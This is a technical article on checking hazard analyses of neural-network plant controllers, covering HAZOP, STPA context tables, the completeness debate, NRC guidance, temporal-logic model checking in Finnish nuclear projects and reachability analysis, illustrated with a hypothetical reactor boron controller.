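# Checking hazard analyses of learned plant controllers: proof, simulation, fault injection and operating experience

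## Learned plant controllers and what a hazard analysis of them produces

Power stations, reactors and chemical works run largely under automatic control. A controller receives measurements from the plant, such as temperatures, flows and power, and sends commands to valves, pumps and control rods. In most plants, engineers wrote the rule that turns measurements into commands. A learned controller gets its rule from data or from trial and error. The rule is usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Before such a controller runs equipment that can injure people, its owners may commission a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system can reach a hazard. A hazard is a state of the plant that can lead to harm under bad conditions.

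A hazard analysis of a learned plant controller produces a list of dangerous commands and their causes. Checking the list is difficult, mainly because the check must also cover anything the list omits, and few published studies try to do this for learned plant controllers. Most of the evidence comes from conventional digital controls, or from learned controllers in vehicles, robots and other machines outside process plants.

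### How a learned controller differs from a conventional loop

A common conventional controller is the PID loop (proportional, integral, derivative). It computes a command u from the error e, the gap between the value the operators want and the value the sensor reports:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The three gains Kp, Ki and Kd fully define the control rule. They set how strongly the loop reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An engineer can read them and work out the command for any error. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook sets out the hazard analysis method STPA, treat the gains as assumptions about how the process responds. If these assumptions are wrong, the loop can issue unsafe commands even when no part has failed, but an engineer can inspect the assumptions.

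Engineers obtain a learned rule in two main ways. In imitation, they record plant states together with the commands of an expert, human or machine, and adjust a neural network until its output matches those commands. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) did this for a reactor in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a score rₜ at each time step t. It adjusts the network to raise the expected value of Σγᵗrₜ, where γ is a factor just below one that makes later scores count for less. Both ideas have a history in the nuclear field, and *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces neural-network control of reactors back to at least the 1990s.

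Nobody can read a learned controller's rule off its trained network. A small network with 50 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 7,489 adjustable numbers, and none of them means anything alone. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *RL-STPA* when they analysed a learned controller for a drone. The logic is spread across the network, so an analyst can hardly isolate what produces a particular command, and examining every combination of state and command at once soon takes too much computation to be feasible.

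The rule can also change when the controller is retrained. British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators, in a joint paper covered by World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, list as a possible benefit of AI that a system could be "dynamically retrained" on new experience. This complicates hazard analysis, because findings about how one version behaves may not hold for the next. Even without new plant data, a fresh training run can alter the behaviour, as Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, saw across 20 random starting points.

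### HAZOP and STPA

The process industries have long relied on HAZOP, the hazard and operability study. A team goes through the plant part by part and uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to imagine deviations from the design intent. For a pipe that carries borated water to a reactor, "no flow" might suggest a closed valve and "more flow" a pump at the wrong speed. The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and which safeguards exist. The current edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) guide to the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers preparation, the examination sessions, and the records and follow-up.

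HAZOP needs a stated intent to deviate from. The pipe has one, but a learned controller may have none for individual commands. Its designers can state what it should achieve, but the flow it should command in a given plant state may not be written down anywhere, in which case "more" has no reference value.

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, begins from commands instead. The analyst looks for unsafe commands in a diagram of controllers and feedback, and parts that work exactly as designed can still produce them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dates the nuclear industry's use of the method to roughly 2011. It has four steps:

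1. State the losses that matter to the people concerned, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control diagram, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. For each command, look for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that leads to a hazard in a given context because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong duration.
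4. Write loss scenarios. A loss scenario is an account of why an unsafe control action would occur, or why the plant would not carry out a safe one.

NRC staff tried the method on a reactor protection system, which is conventional digital control. *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an operator's command to bypass a trip function, which automatically shuts down the reactor. If the operator doesn't give the command during a normal start-up, the reactor may trip unnecessarily. If the operator gives it when a trip is needed, the plant loses a protection assumed in the safety analysis. Under the category "stopped too soon, applied too long", the analyst could only presume that the operator makes certain checks at that point, because the team had not found the checks or the reasons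 for them in the design documents.

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, came closer to analysing a learned plant controller. They applied STPA to the handover of control between an AI system and a human operator in small reactors in general. The unsafe actions they identified include the machine asking the operator to take over too late, when the process is already in a critical phase. They list gaps in the training data among the causes.

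### Illustration: a learned controller for boron

The following case is hypothetical, but its plant data are real. They come from *The OAPS solution* (Dupré and Grossetête, 2026), which describes an advisory system for pressurised water reactors. That system computes its advice by optimisation rather than with a learned model, and an operator acts on the advice. In the hypothetical case, a learned controller replaces both the optimiser and the operator and commands the flows directly.

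The reactor follows changing power demand. When the turbine's output changes, the coolant temperature shifts, and control rods move in the core to correct it. Rods work fast, but they absorb neutrons only where they are, so they push the power towards one end of the core. Boron dissolved in the coolant absorbs neutrons throughout the core and hardly disturbs the power distribution. The controller therefore adds borated water (boration) or fresh water (dilution) to keep the rods from moving far. The pumps typically allow 3 kg/s of boration and 10 kg/s of dilution, and either takes 5 to 15 minutes to act. At full dilution, 3 to 9 tonnes of water enter before any of it takes effect.

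Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, complicates the task. It builds up after a power reduction and decays after a power increase. The controller has to dilute the boron to offset the build-up and add boron to offset the decay, but no instrument measures xenon directly.

Engineers describe the power distribution by the axial offset, (top − bottom) / (top + bottom), where top and bottom are the power produced in the upper and lower halves of the core. The hazard, H-1, is an axial offset more than 5 percentage points from its reference value. If the reference is zero, a core that makes 47% of its power in the upper half and 53% in the lower has an offset of −6%, which is outside the limit. H-1 can lead to fuel damage and lost generation. In STPA, hazards are states of the whole system, so a broken boron meter is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself.

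The operators are at the top of the control diagram. The learned controller, which commands boration and dilution, and the conventional rod controller are side by side below them. Both controllers act on the core, and neither commands the other. The learned controller receives feedback on the power in each half of the core, the rod position, the coolant temperature and the boron concentration, along with a xenon estimate and the demand schedule.

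| Type | Unsafe control action, leading to H-1 | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-1: The controller does not command dilution while xenon builds up after a power reduction. The rods withdraw, and power shifts to the top of the core. | Software estimates the xenon from past power. After a restart it begins from a steady-state value and reports no build-up. |
| Given | UCA-2: The controller commands dilution while xenon decays after a power increase. The rods go in deeper, and power shifts to the bottom. | Engineers merged training records from two sources that used opposite signs for dilution. In part of its range the fitted rule points the wrong way. |
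| Mistimed | UCA-3: The controller switches from dilution to boration too late when a planned power rise becomes a fall. The rods go in before the boron arrives. | The training runs contained no reversals at short notice, so nothing in training fixed the network's output for them. |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: The controller continues dilution after the water already injected is enough to balance the xenon. The rods go in as the surplus arrives. | The boron meter sticks. The inputs show no effect from the dilution, and the network goes on commanding it. |

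Each entry in the middle column follows a pattern that Leveson and Thomas prescribe: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. The context matters most, because dilution is harmless or necessary at other times. A flow command has a size and a direction, so the "given" type also covers commands for too much flow, too little flow or flow in the wrong direction. The right-hand column could include cases where the command was right, such as a boration valve that stays shut when the controller orders it open.

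The stuck meter and the restarted estimate arise during operation, but the merged records and the missing reversals arose before the controller ran. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* that analysts tend to overlook causes that arise before operation. They surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to learned systems, and their table shows only two that drew the development process as well as the operation. The systems included cars, ships, drones and robots, but no process plant. An analyst who drew only the control loop in operation would probably find the stuck meter but could easily miss the merged records.

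### Three questions inside "validation"

An engineer who claims to have validated such a table may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim may be about whether the controller can issue a listed unsafe action and whether the plant then reaches the hazard. The controller can issue the action without the plant reaching the hazard. Suppose tests show that the network continues dilution too long, as in UCA-4. Early in the fuel cycle, the axial offset may leave its band. Late in the cycle, the coolant contains little boron, so the same volume of fresh water removes less of it, as Dupré and Grossetête explain, and the offset may stay within the band. For Leveson and Thomas, a UCA stays on the list if it causes the hazard in at least one context.

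The table deliberately omits whether safeguards would stop an unsafe action. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe action on the list even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may itself fail or fall short. Suppose an alarm sounds at a deviation of 4 points and an operator then closes the dilution valve. The alarm may leave ample time for UCA-1, since xenon builds up over hours, but it may come too late for UCA-4, because closing the valve does not stop the tonnes of water already on their way to the core.

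The list in the illustration has at least one gap. A controller that does not allow for the delay may borate, see no effect, borate again, overshoot and then dilute, building up an oscillation in which each command looks reasonable on its own. No row describes this. Leveson and Thomas call their four types "provably complete", and the oscillation does fit one of them, as a series of mistimed commands. The types may well be complete, but analysts still have to supply the contexts.

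Testing only the listed unsafe actions cannot show whether the list is complete. Suppose a team lists 20 unsafe actions, and testers working from the list reproduce all 20 in a simulator and reach the hazard every time. The plant might have only those 20 unsafe actions, or it might have 40, in which case the team missed half. The testers would score 20 out of 20 either way, so an engineer who thought the two cases equally likely before the tests should still think so afterwards. The same would be true if the second case were 400 unsafe actions instead of 40.

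A team that writes down only the obvious cases will score perfectly, so a perfect score could mean either that a team was careful and missed less than others or that it listed only the obvious cases and missed more.

A search that ignores the list does better. If it finds ten different unsafe actions, all ten will be on the list in plant A, but only about five in plant B. If each of plant B's 40 unsafe actions is equally likely to be found, the chance that all ten are on the list is about 1 in 4,600. That assumption is the weak point, because the unsafe actions that the analysts overlooked may also be ones that a search seldom finds.

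## What it could mean for a hazard analysis to be complete

A team can also defend its list of unsafe actions by explaining how it built the list. If it worked through every combination of a fixed set of terms, it can show that it skipped none of them. The list can still miss unsafe actions that the terms don't cover, and engineers disagree about how much the terms leave out.

### Relative completeness

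In *Ontological Analysis* (2005), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, poses a two-part "completeness question": have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? He holds that HAZOP cannot answer it. A HAZOP team starts by choosing a representation of the plant, such as a piping diagram, and the choice depends on the engineers' skill. The team then applies the guide words only to what that representation contains.

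Ladkin's remedy begins with a vocabulary that lists every object in the representation, its properties and its relations to other objects. The team then applies the HAZOP guide words to that list. If a team lists 12 properties of a boron system, such as flow, concentration and valve position, and uses seven guide words, it has 84 questions and can show an outsider that it answered them all. But if the list has no term for the temperature of the borated water, none of those questions leads the team to consider that boric acid could crystallise in the cold and block a pipe.

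To catch omissions in the representation itself, Ladkin starts from a description of the system so simple that a mistake would be easy to see. Engineers add detail in small steps and prove that each version satisfies the one before. In the 1990s Ladkin's group did this for a mobile-phone protocol. The simplest description was a queue in which messages leave in the order they entered, with one operation to add a message and one to remove it. Dirk Henkel wrote out the proofs from the queue down to the protocol by hand, in about 100 pages. Anyone who accepts the proofs only needs to ask whether the description of the queue is complete. Ladkin concedes that other systems may not reduce to anything so familiar.

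The idea came up again in January 2016, when the engineer Matthew Squair asked a system safety mailing list whether functional hazard analysis finds all the hazards it should. In this method, a team takes each function of a system and asks how it could go wrong. Squair's project was about to commit to a large programme of it. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) advised teams to aim for relative completeness by stating an objective criterion and showing that they have identified every hazard that falls under it. Ladkin said they should then ask which phenomena the criterion does not cover, and try to describe those.

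As evidence, Ladkin cited an example from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist, used formal analysis to show that the hazard analysis in the example was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson had also missed. This suggests that a fixed vocabulary helps analysts find more. But Jackson's careful mathematical analysis still had gaps, and there is no particular reason to think that Sanders found everything.

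### Rae's objection

Drew Rae, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, doubted in the same thread that this kind of completeness was the main problem. Rae (2016) distinguished an analysis that is incomplete on its own terms from one that leaves something outside its bounds or loses it in the modelling. Rae granted that a team could in theory settle whether its analysis is complete on its own terms, but only if the team had a complete causal model of the system and kept that model accurate. Rae also thought functional hazard analysis was a poor fit for chemical plants, where the hazards are a different kind of thing from the functions.

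Ladkin answered that, as far as he knew, the critics had never carried out an analysis by his method. Rae replied with a sharper objection, that the more effort people put into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world and the more likely it is that the safety problems lie outside the analysis. Rae also argued that anyone who claims to have a better method must show that a company is more likely to build a better system by using it. Trials in which the method's advocates choose both the analysts and the problem would not be enough for Rae, a complaint that seems to apply to the textbook example.

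Ladkin replied the same day but did not address the point about the real world. His intended audience was people who carry out hazard analyses commercially, most of whom, in his experience, care about relative completeness. He maintained that a team can achieve it and demonstrate it objectively to third parties such as assessors. The next day he left the issue of validity to another contributor, Martyn Thomas, and challenged the list's members to quote any respected advocate of formal methods who had exaggerated what the methods can do.

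Martyn Thomas (2016) argued that once engineers have worked out what a system should do, writing it down formally cannot weaken that work. He said it would probably expose oversights, and that anything they could not describe formally was a sign of missing knowledge. Rae replied that the problems come from effort and delay. A bigger model needs more people, and they are often not the ones who know the design best. It also takes longer to build, and its owners are reluctant to change it, so it falls behind the design. In the worst case Rae had seen, a team finished its functional analysis two years after the design was final.

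Martyn Thomas seems right that precision alone does not reduce what engineers know. Whether Rae is right depends on how much the model costs and how fast the design changes. Neither side gave measurements, and Rae presented the opening remarks as opinion and experience. Both positions can be true of the same analysis, since a team may honestly show an assessor 84 answered questions while boric acid is blocking the pipe.

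### A table of contexts

STPA has a criterion of the kind Ladkin recommends, which John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, worked out for Sandia National Laboratories. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012), Thomas writes the pattern behind the boron entries as four items: the source (S), which is the controller; the type (T); the control action (CA), which is the command; and the context (C). The context is a set of conditions that each give one variable one value, such as "train motion: moving". The type is either "provided" or "not provided". Thomas needs only two types, where the handbook has four, because he handles timing separately. For a command that the controller gives, the analyst also judges whether giving it too early or too late would be hazardous, and "stop opening the doors" counts as a separate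 command.

With K commands and variables that can take n₁, n₂, … nₘ values, the number of rows to judge is

2 × K × (n₁ × n₂ × … × nₘ).

Thomas's example is a conventional controller for train doors. For the command to open the doors, he uses three variables with two values each: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is aligned with a platform. These combine into eight contexts, but his table covers them in five rows. If the train is moving, for instance, its alignment makes no difference.

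The hypothetical boron controller has two commands, boration and dilution. Suppose its analysts choose three variables. Fresh water from earlier commands may or may not be on its way to the core, which makes two values. Xenon may be building up, steady or decaying, which makes three. The axial offset may lie towards the top or the bottom of the core, which makes two. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 contexts, and two commands, each given or withheld, make 48 rows. Six of them are:

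| Command | Type | Fresh water on its way | Xenon | Axial offset | Can it lead to H-1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Withheld | No | Building up | Top | Yes (UCA-1) |
| Dilution | Withheld | Yes | Building up | Top | Depends on the amount of water |
| Dilution | Given | No | Building up | Top | No, the core needs it |
| Dilution | Given | No | Decaying | Bottom | Yes (UCA-2) |
| Boration | Given | No | Building up | Top | Yes |
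| Boration | Given | No | Decaying | Bottom | No, the core needs it |

The fifth row adds an unsafe action that is not among the four in the original illustration. Boration during a xenon build-up makes the rods withdraw further and pushes the power towards the top. An analyst who has to fill in every row is unlikely to miss this. The second row has no clear answer because "yes" is too coarse a value for the water. The analysts would have to split it into "too little" and "enough".

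The last row shows how a full table can still be wrong. Its verdict is correct if no borated water is on its way. If the controller borated ten minutes ago and has seen no effect yet, a second boration may overshoot, which is how the oscillation missing from the original list begins. The analysts tracked fresh water but not borated water, so both situations fall into the same row, and the analysts could complete all 48 rows without finding the problem.

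Thomas takes the variables from the wording of the hazards. This works for the train, whose hazards mention the motion, the platform, the doorway and the emergency. But H-1 mentions only the axial offset, so the rule, if applied strictly, would leave the boron table with one variable, and nobody could judge whether dilution is safe without knowing how the xenon is changing. The other variables have to come from someone who understands the plant. The verdicts also depend on the list of hazards. Thomas's table doesn't class doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop as unsafe, but he notes that they would be if the team counted inconvenience to passengers as a hazard.

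Each added yes/no variable doubles the table. Recording whether the boron meter is drifting would turn the 48 rows into 96, though STPA would usually treat drift as a cause and leave it to the loss scenarios. The stage of the fuel cycle is part of the context, and recording it as early or late would also double the table. Ten more yes/no variables would turn 48 rows into 49,152. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, concludes from this exponential growth that exhaustive analysis is infeasible. That holds for a large system if analysts have to judge each row by hand. Merging rows helps, as in the train example. Because the four items are precise, software can also generate rows and turn the unsafe ones into logic for automatic checking, but it cannot detect that the analysts forgot the borated water.

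### Checking each step of an STPA

The context table covers only the search for unsafe actions. A team may also have left a loss off its list or a controller out of its diagram. Sadeghi's doctoral thesis at Dalhousie University, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), develops a framework for checking an STPA step by step. It consists of 15 tests of the analysis's comprehensiveness, accuracy and credibility, and draws on ideas about validation from related fields. Comprehensiveness is the closest of these to completeness. In the boron example, the missing oscillation would presumably count against comprehensiveness, and a row with the wrong verdict against accuracy.

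Sadeghi's earlier research found that researchers did not commonly validate their analyses, and that practitioners found validation hard because they lacked clear guidance. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* reviewed 151 articles published in *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019 to see whether some fields did better. It found no relationship between how often authors considered validation and the industry they studied (p = 0.60), and no detectable difference by country, type of model or stage of the system's life. With 151 articles spread over many industries, the review could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no sign that any industry had solved the problem.

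Sadeghi then interviewed STPA experts about the framework, and Sadeghi and Goerlandt (2023) reported the results in *Reasonableness of a proposed System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) validation framework*, published in a journal on loss prevention in the process industries. The experts valued the clear guidance on how to validate each step and found some of the more theoretical tests interesting enough to consider in practice. These are opinions about whether the tests make sense. Finding out whether the tests reveal omissions would require applying them to an STPA with known gaps and counting how many they expose. Sadeghi also calls for further testing of the framework's practical usefulness.

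### What the American nuclear regulator asked for

In 2011 the NRC office responsible for new reactors asked the agency's researchers for help with reviewing hazard analyses of digital safety systems, because the agency had no explicit guidance on the subject. The researchers found very little published material and turned to outside experts. NRC's *Draft Research Information Letter 1101* (2013) sets out what a hazard analysis in its scope has to achieve:

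1. The analysts identify all losses of concern and trace them correctly from the plant down to the instrumentation and control system.
2. They identify all hazards that lead to the loss of the safety functions assigned to that system.
3. They identify the causes, including contributory ones.
4. They identify requirements and constraints to match.

The first two conditions include the word "all", but the conditions provide no way to test it. The draft was meant to support staff "in the exercise of judgment" during a licensing review. It did not cover risk calculation, so a reviewer could not use it to accept an analysis on the ground that any missing hazards were improbable. Reviewers would instead work from examples of how hazards enter during development, each with conditions that make it less likely. Licensing offices could turn these conditions into review criteria, as the NRC was doing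 for mPower, a small modular reactor design. One example is an inadequate definition of the boundary of the system being analyzed. This is close to Rae's worry, because analysts would not consider a hazard outside that boundary.

The draft is presented as a technical basis, not a regulatory guide, and had not been validated for use beyond the project that prompted it. It covers digital systems that perform safety functions, so a learned controller that adjusts boron in normal operation would probably fall outside its scope unless the controller could defeat one of those functions.

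### What a learned controller adds

Retraining affects only some parts of a hazard analysis. The 48 verdicts in the boron table concern the plant and the hazard, so they remain valid as long as the plant, the commands and the list of hazards stay the same. Dilution while xenon decays, for example, is dangerous whichever network commands it. The loss scenarios may not remain valid, because many describe how a particular network came to behave as it does. Rae's complaint about delay is therefore more serious here than for a conventional design. If the owners retrain every month, an analysis that takes two years will describe a controller 24 versions old by the time it is finished.

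Harel argues that engineers cannot rely on constraints set during design, because AI components change their behaviour in service. He proposes that designers define a limited number of operating scenarios. In service, the system would continuously check that all its parts were working to the same scenario, and would fall back on conservative actions whenever it could not tell which scenario applied. This moves part of the work from the hazard analysis to a monitor, whose list of scenarios can also be incomplete. Harel's examples include the Therac-25 radiation machine and the Three Mile Island reactor, both of which had conventional controls.

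Ladkin's chain of proofs is also hard to build for a learned controller. Engineers could write the simple description at the top, "keep the axial offset within 5 points of its reference", but training does not add detail to it in small steps. Training goes straight from a score or a set of records to the network's thousands of numbers, so there are no intermediate versions to prove anything about. Engineers have to prove the property of the finished network directly or look for violations by testing.

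Decisions about training contain some of what a specification would, and an analyst can examine them. DeepSTPA, which Qi and colleagues proposed alongside their 2023 survey, extends the STPA diagram to cover the developers. It treats designing the score for reinforcement learning as a control action, and designing a score that omits a secondary goal as an unsafe one. The diagram also covers the layers of the network, where an unsuitable filter may discard information that the controller needs. Qi and colleagues demonstrated the method on a learned emergency-braking system for cars and rated it as covering hazards and causes "comprehensively", whereas they rated ordinary STPA as covering them "partially". They based these ratings on the reasoning that a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones. That is plausible, but a longer list may still miss the hazards that matter. Ladkin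 would presumably call this a larger vocabulary, and an analyst would still have to ask what lies outside it.

An analyst can use the larger diagram only with access to the people and records it describes. *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), an interview study, found that STPA assumes conditions that car development does not fully meet, because the work is distributed and the design exists at several levels of abstraction. A plant owner who buys a trained controller could have a similar problem. If the supplier keeps the training records, the owner's analysts cannot check whether two sources used opposite signs for dilution, the cause of UCA-2.

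Inputs that leave the training data are harder still to fit into a table. An analyst might add a variable for whether the plant state lies inside the data, but its value is hard to determine because every measurement can be within its recorded range while the combination is new. If a controller has ten inputs and the analysts divide each into five bands, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A year of records at one per minute contains 525,600 entries, so it can cover at most 5.4% of them. Many of the rest are physically impossible, but the real coverage is likely to be far below 5.4% because a plant spends most of the year in a few familiar states. The analysts therefore need a rule for when a new state is close enough to a recorded one, and if the rule is too loose, they will mark unfamiliar states as familiar.

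## Model checking and proof that an unsafe action cannot occur

Each unsafe row of a context table gives a command and the conditions that make it dangerous. Engineers can rewrite the row as a logical formula and have a computer check whether the controller can ever violate it. This has become standard practice for conventional control logic in the Finnish nuclear industry. Checking neural networks requires different mathematics, which researchers have mainly tried on systems much simpler than a power plant.

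### From an unsafe control action to a formula

UCA-2 in the boron illustration is dilution while xenon decays, which is dangerous when the power already lies towards the bottom of the core. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about sequences of steps. In LTL, the requirement that UCA-2 never happens is

G((xenon = decaying ∧ offset = bottom) → ¬dilute).

The sign ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". G stands for "globally" and requires what follows to hold at every step of a run. The formula therefore requires that the controller never command dilution while xenon is decaying and the offset lies towards the bottom. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) uses this pattern, G(context → ¬command), for every unsafe action of the "given" type.

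Timing and duration need two more operators: X, "at the next step", and F, "at this or some later step". UCA-4 is dilution that goes on after the water already injected is enough. If "needed" stands for the period in which the core still needs more fresh water, the rule becomes

G((needed ∧ dilute) → X(¬needed → ¬dilute)).

If the controller is diluting while the core needs it, and the need has ended by the next step, the dilution must have ended too.

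The "withheld" type is ambiguous. For UCA-1, a strict reading requires dilution at every step of a xenon build-up, while a loose one requires it at least once before the build-up ends. Petzold and von Hanxleden prefer the loose reading, because the strict one also rules out commands that come too late or stop too soon. Neither reading suits the boron controller, because dilution at every step for hours would overshoot (UCA-4), and a single short burst at the end of the build-up would satisfy the loose reading. Engineers would probably want a deadline, which they can write in signal temporal logic, described by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. For example, G(build-up starts → F[0,10] dilute) requires dilution within ten minutes of the start of a build-up, though someone who knows the plant has to set the actual limit.

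Mistakes in translation are easy to make. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues earlier wrote the rule for "too late" as G((context → command) ∧ ¬(context U command)), where U means "until". Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that this formula rejects a run in which the command is on from the moment the context begins. In fact, it rejects every run in which the context occurs, because the first half requires the command whenever the context holds and the second half rules that out. An engineer would soon notice this mistake, since even a perfect controller fails the check, but a formula that is too weak is more dangerous because a bad controller passes.

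A controller that never dilutes satisfies the UCA-2 formula. Petzold and von Hanxleden therefore add "desired control actions" to STPA, so that the formulas also require the controller to do what it is meant to do.

### How a model checker finds a violation

A model checker takes a formula and a finite-state model, and explores every state the model can reach. Suppose a conventional boron controller works in ten-minute steps. When it detects a xenon build-up, it starts a dilution that lasts three steps. The state consists of the xenon trend (building up, steady or decaying) and the number of dilution steps left (0 to 3), which makes 12 combinations. The trend can't jump from building up to decaying without a steady step in between. Leaving out the offset keeps the model small, and the formula to check is then G(xenon = decaying → ¬dilute).

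The checker begins with steady xenon and no dilution, then visits every state it can reach in one step, in two steps, and so on. Within three steps it has covered eight states, and one of them violates the formula. It returns the path to that state as a counterexample:

1. Xenon is steady and the controller is idle.
2. Xenon starts to build up.
3. Xenon is steady again, but the controller has begun its three steps of dilution.
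4. Xenon decays, with two steps of dilution left.

The designers might respond by making the controller stop as soon as the build-up ends. On the next run, the checker would check every reachable state and find no violation, which would prove the property for this model.

Real control logic has far too many states to check one at a time. The checker NuSMV handles large groups of states at once by describing each group with a compact formula. Bounded model checking is faster still, but it gives a weaker proof because it only searches runs up to a chosen length and could miss a violation in a longer run.

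### Model checking in Finnish nuclear projects

VTT, Finland's state research centre, has used NuSMV on nuclear instrumentation and control (I&C) logic since 2008. The work covers the Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the control system renewal at Loviisa and the planned Hanhikivi 1 plant. All of it concerns conventional digital logic, mostly for protection and other safety functions. By 2020, VTT had found 66 confirmed design issues, according to *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021).

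Of the 66 issues, 22 could make equipment start or stop when it should not. Exact, millisecond-scale timing contributed to 20, and wrong or ill-timed operator actions to 18. Eight came from the interaction of several systems, and in five the logic froze permanently in one state. An issue could belong to more than one of these groups. The formulas that exposed the issues were often simple. Those of the form G(p → q), which is also the form of the UCA-2 formula, exposed 13.

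One issue concerned a safety function that uses a high set point while the temperature is high and a low one afterwards. The operator should be able to reset it to the low value once the temperature is normal. In the counterexample, the operator presses reset while the temperature is still high. The high set point then stays in force after the temperature returns to normal, and the operator can't clear it until the temperature has fallen further. The original model had 56 function blocks and 6.6 × 10¹³ reachable states, and NuSMV needed 5 to 15 seconds on a laptop processor. The analyst found the problem while checking a requirement that did not directly concern it. A counterexample is a complete run of the logic, so it can expose an unsafe action that nobody had listed.

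Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes further cases. In one, the logic should let operators disconnect only one of three redundant subsystems at a time. But if an operator turns the second switch on at the exact moment the first goes off, then changes from the second to the third in the same way, the logic registers only one active switch throughout and disconnects all three subsystems. In another, a block outputs zero for at least ten seconds after start-up, so the required action cannot be triggered during that time, however high the measured level. This second case resembles the loss scenario for UCA-1, in which the xenon estimate restarts from a wrong value.

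Analysts at a HAZOP meeting would probably not think of the switch sequence, and testers would probably not try it. STUK, the Finnish regulator, considers that some of these defects may be practically impossible to find in field tests or on a plant simulator, because testers can try only a limited number of signal and timing combinations. The issues ranged in importance from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function.

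The count of 66 doesn't measure how much hazard analyses miss. In Pakonen's worked example, the formula comes from a requirement for the logic, not from a list of unsafe actions. The models also left out most hardware failures. VTT later added single failures to models from its projects with negligible extra computation, after earlier attempts had been too demanding. Finnish work on the subject has continued with a 2025 conference paper about two older reactors, *Formal Safety Assessment Methods in Olkiluoto 1&2 NPP I&C Renewal Project DIMA*.

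### Why a network needs reachability analysis

A neural network takes continuous quantities as inputs and mixes them through weighted sums, so it has no manageable list of states to search. Analysts could divide each input into bands, but the network may respond safely at one point in a band and unsafely at another. Reachability analysis works with whole ranges of values instead. It starts from a set X₀ of plant states, computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach one step later, and repeats:

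Xₜ₊₁ ⊇ { f(x, π(x)) : x ∈ Xₜ }.

Here π is the controller, f is the plant model, and ⊇ means "contains". If none of the computed sets overlaps the hazard, no run from X₀ can reach the hazard within that number of steps. The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones because exact sets are too hard to compute.

Suppose a tank's level x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At each step 0.1 flows in, and the controller lets out u = max(0, 2x − 1). The controller is a network with a single ReLU, a very common unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The next level is x + 0.1 − u, and the hazard is a level above 0.65.

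Simple interval arithmetic computes each range separately. The quantity 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so u lies between 0 and 0.2. Since x + 0.1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the method bounds the next level between 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. The upper bound exceeds the limit of 0.65, but the level cannot reach 0.7. That would require x = 0.6 and no outflow, and at x = 0.6 the controller lets out 0.2. The bound is too high because the method ignores the dependence of u on x.

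Splitting the range at 0.5 and keeping the current level as a symbol, x, solves this. When x is below 0.5, the outflow is zero and the next level is x + 0.1. When x is above 0.5, the next level is x + 0.1 − (2x − 1) = 1.1 − x. In both cases the next level lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so it can't pass 0.65.

| Method | Range for the next level |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Split at 0.5, interval arithmetic on each half | 0.4 to 0.7 |
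| Split at 0.5, x kept as a symbol | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Two straight-line bounds, no split | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| True range | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The straight-line bounds are closest to what current software does. Over the whole range, u lies between x − 0.5 and x − 0.4, so the x cancels in x + 0.1 − u, which must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The result depends on choosing a good lower line, since the equally valid bound u ≥ 0 gives a maximum of 0.7 again. The tool α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, adjusts the slope of such lines automatically for every unit of a large network. It first searches for a violation. If it finds none, it computes bounds, and if these are too loose it splits the region into ever smaller pieces, tens of thousands of which it can process at once. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time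 runs out, "unknown".

Loose bounds get looser over time. Interval arithmetic puts the tank level between 0 and 0.8 after two steps and between −0.5 and 0.9 after three, although a negative level is impossible. Computing the exact range instead shows that any level between 0.5 and 0.6 leads to another level in that range, so the tank stays below 0.65 forever and there is no need to compute further steps.

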